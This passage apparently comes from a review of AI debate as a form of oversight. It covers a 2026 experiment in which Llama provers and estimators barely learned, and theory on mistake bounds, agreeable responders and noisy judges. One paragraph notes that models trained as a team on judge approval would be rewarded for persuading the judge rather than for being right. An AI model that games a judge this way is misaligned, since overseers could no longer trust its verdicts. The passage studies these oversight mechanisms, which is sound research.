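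In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players on questions from QuALITY. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, and larger models checked the final claims. For a claim with truth value $y$ (1 if true, 0 if false) and estimated probability $p$, the estimator's reward was $-(y-p)^2$. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a reward of $-0.25$ per claim, so its reward should improve as soon as it learns anything reliable.

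The estimator and prover learned very little. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its error fluctuated widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and with the larger models it hovered near zero. In a printed debate, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5, and the prover's smaller claims had little connection to the original claim.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game with the right incentives doesn't necessarily lead to the right behaviour when models learn by small adjustments to their weights. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their conclusion is plausible as a general warning, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because training barely changed the prover. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and it had at most 20 updates, one every fifth iteration over 100 iterations.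 The experiment therefore can't show what behaviour the game's incentives would produce in a prover that had learned to play.

Training is difficult in practice, though. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator by itself on claims with reliable labels, and only then letting the prover exploit the estimator's mistakes.

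### Learning from verdicts in theory

Most theory about debate assumes that the players already know how the judge will react, and analyzes who wins. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask how many mistakes the players make while they are still learning how the judge reacts. In each round a question arrives, the Proposer gives an answer, the Proposer and the Responder argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The players never see the true answer. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false, whatever the verdict.

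One of their examples shows why the opponent's effort matters. The same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The judge always reaches the truth after hearing the strong argument, but sides with whatever the Responder says after hearing the weak one. The Proposer doesn't know which is which, so it starts by choosing at random and keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins.

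The Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the false answer and the weak argument. If the Responder always agrees, a Proposer that starts this way wins every round and never learns, so the expected number of mistakes over 100 rounds is at least 25. If the Responder always disagrees, the weak argument always loses, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

The usual objective doesn't count an agreeable Responder as a failure, though its behavior may look like bad play. In the worst case, the Proposer always has an argument that can't lose, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does, and the objective rates every strategy as equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided.

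Even with this better objective, opponents can learn much less than partners. In another of their examples, two cooperating players make at most one mistake in total, because there is only one answer they don't already know. An opposed Proposer can't guarantee that it will lose fewer than half its debates, because it can't predict which argument will hold up on each new question. In the worst case, it also gives a false answer in half of all rounds.

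Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training more. But the partners in their theory try to reduce the true number of mistakes. Developers who train an answering model and a critic as a team can reward them for reducing mistakes when the correct answers are known. When the answers aren't known, the obvious shared reward is the judge's approval. Both models would then be rewarded for persuading the judge, and neither would have a reason to object.

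Lechner and colleagues' other main result concerns a judge that is sometimes wrong. Suppose cooperating players would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge. The researchers construct cases where $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$, and they prove that some strategy makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, a wrong label causes only about one extra mistake in the long run. With $d = 10$, a wrong verdict in a debate could cause roughly ten times as many, ignoring constant factors. A verdict reveals the truth only indirectly, through what it implies about the judge, so one false verdict can spoil the conclusions the players draw from many others.

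These are worst cases, in which the environment chooses the most damaging questions and errors. A language model also starts training with much mathematical knowledge, whereas the players in the theory have to work out the answers from the verdicts. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice improved from just under 67% to about 75% even though the judge made mistakes throughout.
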